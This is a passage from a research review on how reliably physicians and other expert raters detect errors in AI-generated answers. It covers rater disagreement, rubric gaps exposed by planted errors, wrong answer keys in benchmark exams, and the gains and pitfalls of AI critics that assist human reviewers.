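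Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians could not explain the disagreement. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although these problems account for only about 3% of the variation.

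Physicians did not detectably agree more when they judged answers in their own specialty. This is only weak evidence against the finding that biology and history graduate students performed better in their own fields. Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had judged, and they measured agreement instead of accuracy.

Agreement between expert raters varies widely across studies. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, nine physicians rated AI-written hospital notes with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.326, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, three physicians who scored accuracy agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.852. The two statistics are not directly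 comparable, and the answers about rare diseases ranged from poor to nearly perfect, which makes agreement easier.

Raters, human or AI, can agree and still be wrong, as when two physicians both overlook the same wrong dose. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison on 3,000 HealthBench judgements and found that GPT-4.1 matched physicians slightly better than they matched each other (0.707 against 0.681 on macro-F1, a score that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight). The AI grader could therefore stand in for a typical physician on this task, but it may also share physicians' mistakes.

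### Criteria that experts write in advance

In tests such as HealthBench, the AI grader checks only the criteria that experts have written, so the experts must anticipate possible errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by planting one error in each of many AI answers. One kind of error changed a blood-pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. Others gave a wrong dose, left out a reason not to use a drug or invented a study.

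Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, assessed a sample of 117 altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change a patient's diagnosis or management. Yet the original and altered answers most often received the same score.

Farrow and colleagues calculated how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half. Perfect criteria would score 1, and criteria that made no distinction would score 0.5. HealthBench scored 0.599. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with HealthBench's eleven, scored close to 0.5.

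The criteria worked best when they included the specific fact that had been altered. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors they missed most, although the clinical reviewers strongly agreed that these errors mattered. A physician may write "recommends an appropriate painkiller" without thinking to add the maximum dose, so an answer that names the right drug at a dangerous dose can pass. The same physician might have noticed the dose when reading the answer. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in how these tests use expertise more than a lack of knowledge among the experts.

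### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

Experts can also put errors into the answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very difficult questions from subject specialists. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, checked the chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature and judged about 29% of the answers to be wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organisers, later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

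The exam's errors extend beyond chemistry and biology to physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and revise the exam, found that such flaws distort both accuracy scores and measures of how well models judge their own confidence.

The Decoder reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. They therefore had little chance to catch an error, especially outside their exact specialty. The results reflect hurried checking more than what an expert can do with enough time.

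The way the organisers chose questions probably raised the error rate too. They accepted questions only if leading AI models had failed to give the answer in the key. If specialists submitted 1,000 questions, 50 of them with the wrong answer in the key, and the models correctly answered 80% of the other 950, the organisers would discard 760 sound questions and keep 190. They would also keep nearly all 50 with wrong keys, because a model that gave the true answer would appear to have failed. About 21% of the accepted questions would then have wrong keys, compared with 5% of those submitted.

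An answer key is most likely to be wrong where an AI disagrees with it, so raters who judge only those disagreements need to check the key as carefully as the AI's answer.

### How many errors one or two raters might catch

No published study seems to give a general rate at which specialists catch errors in AI answers, but the story experiments allow a rough estimate of how often readers use what they know. The readers who caught 30% of the errors in stories knew enough to catch about 70%, so they used the relevant knowledge about 43% of the time (30 ÷ 70).

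An expert rater who knows 95% of the relevant facts but uses them no more often than those readers did would catch about 41% of the errors (0.95 × 0.43). Knowing 25 percentage points more of the facts would raise detection by only 11 points.

The calculation ignores the possibility that experts also use their knowledge more often. They may well do so, since the biology and history graduate students caught about two thirds of the errors in their own fields. If they knew 95% of the facts, they must have used that knowledge about 70% of the time. The table compares the results and adds a second rater who works independently.

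| Rater | Facts known | How often known facts are used | Errors one rater catches | Errors at least one of two raters catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story reader | 70% | 43% | 30% | 51% |
| Expert who uses knowledge equally often | 95% | 43% | 41% | 65% |
| Expert who uses knowledge more often | 95% | 70% | 67% | 89% |

Expert raters may do worse on AI answers than the graduate students did on short questions, because an AI answer can run to several paragraphs and contain dozens of claims, most of them true. Paying raters more may not help much, since higher stakes made Speckmann and Unkelbach's students more cautious but hardly better at finding errors.

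As with peer reviewers, a second rater adds less if both miss the same plausible errors. If half the errors are obvious and half are plausible, and each rater catches 70% of the obvious ones and 12% of the plausible ones, each catches 41% overall. Together they catch 57%, instead of the 65% expected if their misses were independent.

The share of errors caught also depends on how developers combine ratings. The figures in the table apply when one objection is enough to stop an answer. If three independent raters each catch 41% of errors and the majority decides, they catch only about 36%, fewer than one rater alone. This is because, when anyone notices an error, more often than not only one rater does, and the other two outvote them. Following up every objection avoids this but means investigating more false alarms.

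*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives some evidence that having two physicians answer each question and then resolving their disagreements improves accuracy. Physicians working alone correctly answered 22 of 30 medical exam questions (73%). Two physicians answered each of 60 other questions, and a further step settled any disagreement, which gave 55 correct answers (92%). The size of the benefit is uncertain because the samples were small and the questions differed. Answering an exam question is also a different task from judging an AI answer.

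### Looking up facts and checking one claim at a time

The case for expert raters is stronger than the story experiments suggest, because raters are asked to judge accuracy and have no plot to distract them. They can also consult guidelines and papers, split an answer into separate claims and use AI to look for errors they missed. Each of these differences could lead them to use their knowledge more often or rely less on memory.

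In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed AI answers to scholarly questions. All ten pointed out incorrect content, although the researchers had not told them which kinds of error to expect. Several worried that plausible mistakes would mislead non-experts. The result shows that specialists find some errors that matter, but it does not show what share of them they find.

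Expert reviewers can miss errors even when they have time and reference material. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had programmers insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Other programmers, with a median of five years' experience in the language, reviewed the code. They could run it and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. AI critics, models that list possible faults in an answer, caught substantially more of the bugs than the programmers did.

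McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' results mainly to short reviews. The reviewers also didn't know some software libraries, and some bugs were hard to find. The short reviews suggest that the reviewers, like Greenhalgh with her three fatal flaws, may have stopped before finding everything they could. The comparison was not biased towards the AI critics, because the programmers who inserted the bugs were told to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed.

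Web searches have similar limits in tests with non-specialists. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, individual accuracy was 82.7%. Majority votes helped because most workers were right about most sentences, but they might not help with errors that most people miss. Specialists would know which sources to trust and might do considerably better with the same search engine.

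Checking separate claims lets experts find very small errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert review covered 100 claims about heart disease that an AI verifier had already accepted. Five were wrong, though all five were close to the truth. One error, which appeared in two answers, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another turned a moderately strong recommendation into the strongest kind.

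These are the plausible errors likely to remain after a first check. The review shows that experts can catch them when comparing a single claim with a guideline, but not how many they missed, because nobody had planted a known number of errors. It also suggests using experts' time on accepted claims that a second AI judge disputes, since 27.3% of those were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the other accepted claims. The percentages imply that only 11 of the 100 claims were disputed, so the 27.3% figure is very uncertain.

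AI can also do the first round of claim-by-claim checking. Farrow and colleagues used an AI system to split answers into claims and search for evidence on each one. It flagged about 78% of 380 planted errors that had left the HealthBench score unchanged, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong, but an expert would still have to investigate many false alarms.

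### AI critics and experts working together

AI critics help reviewers find more errors, but they also report some that don't exist. In the study by McAleese and colleagues, programmers with a critic wrote more complete reviews than programmers without one. Their reviews were no more complete than the critic's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, so the programmers contributed mainly by removing the critic's false alarms.

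McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. Part of this difference arises because the critic selected suspicious answers, and part could arise because reviewers trusted a persuasive critique. Still, some serious errors had passed the first rater and were about to enter the training data as examples of good answers.

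A later study, *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), found many missed errors in a similar way. Researchers used AI to suggest further errors in a collection of summaries that people had already checked against their sources, then reviewed each suggestion themselves. The number of confirmed errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original collection listed as free of contradictions with the source, 128 contained at least one.

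Seeing an AI model's suggestions can also make experts more likely to agree with it. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts assigned topics to passages of text. Their labels matched an AI model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Choosing a topic is more subjective than checking a fact, and some of the suggestions may have improved the experts' labels. But the size of the change suggests that automation bias affects expert raters as well as doctors.

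Raters' accuracy depends on what the AI system shows them. Jain and colleagues tested different kinds of assistance on the sentences their AI checker was least sure about. Search results and quoted evidence raised workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Also showing workers the checker's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the verdict was right but less accurate when it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall.

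Once workers had more practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, lowered their accuracy. These workers were not specialists, but the result is a reason for concern about specialists, who start with more skill and may gain less from an AI assistant and lose more accuracy when it is wrong.

The most accurate method in that study let the AI checker decide the sentences it had high confidence about, while groups of people who could see the evidence decided the rest by majority vote. This method was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI checker alone. It depends on the checker having low confidence when it is wrong, because nobody reviews its high-confidence mistakes.

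Showing raters both sides of an argument can also reduce the influence of a single AI opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. A debate between two systems raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, lowered it by 1.3%. The judges were not medical specialists. A debate might help specialists less, because they already know many of the arguments, or more, because one of the systems could point out a claim they had overlooked.
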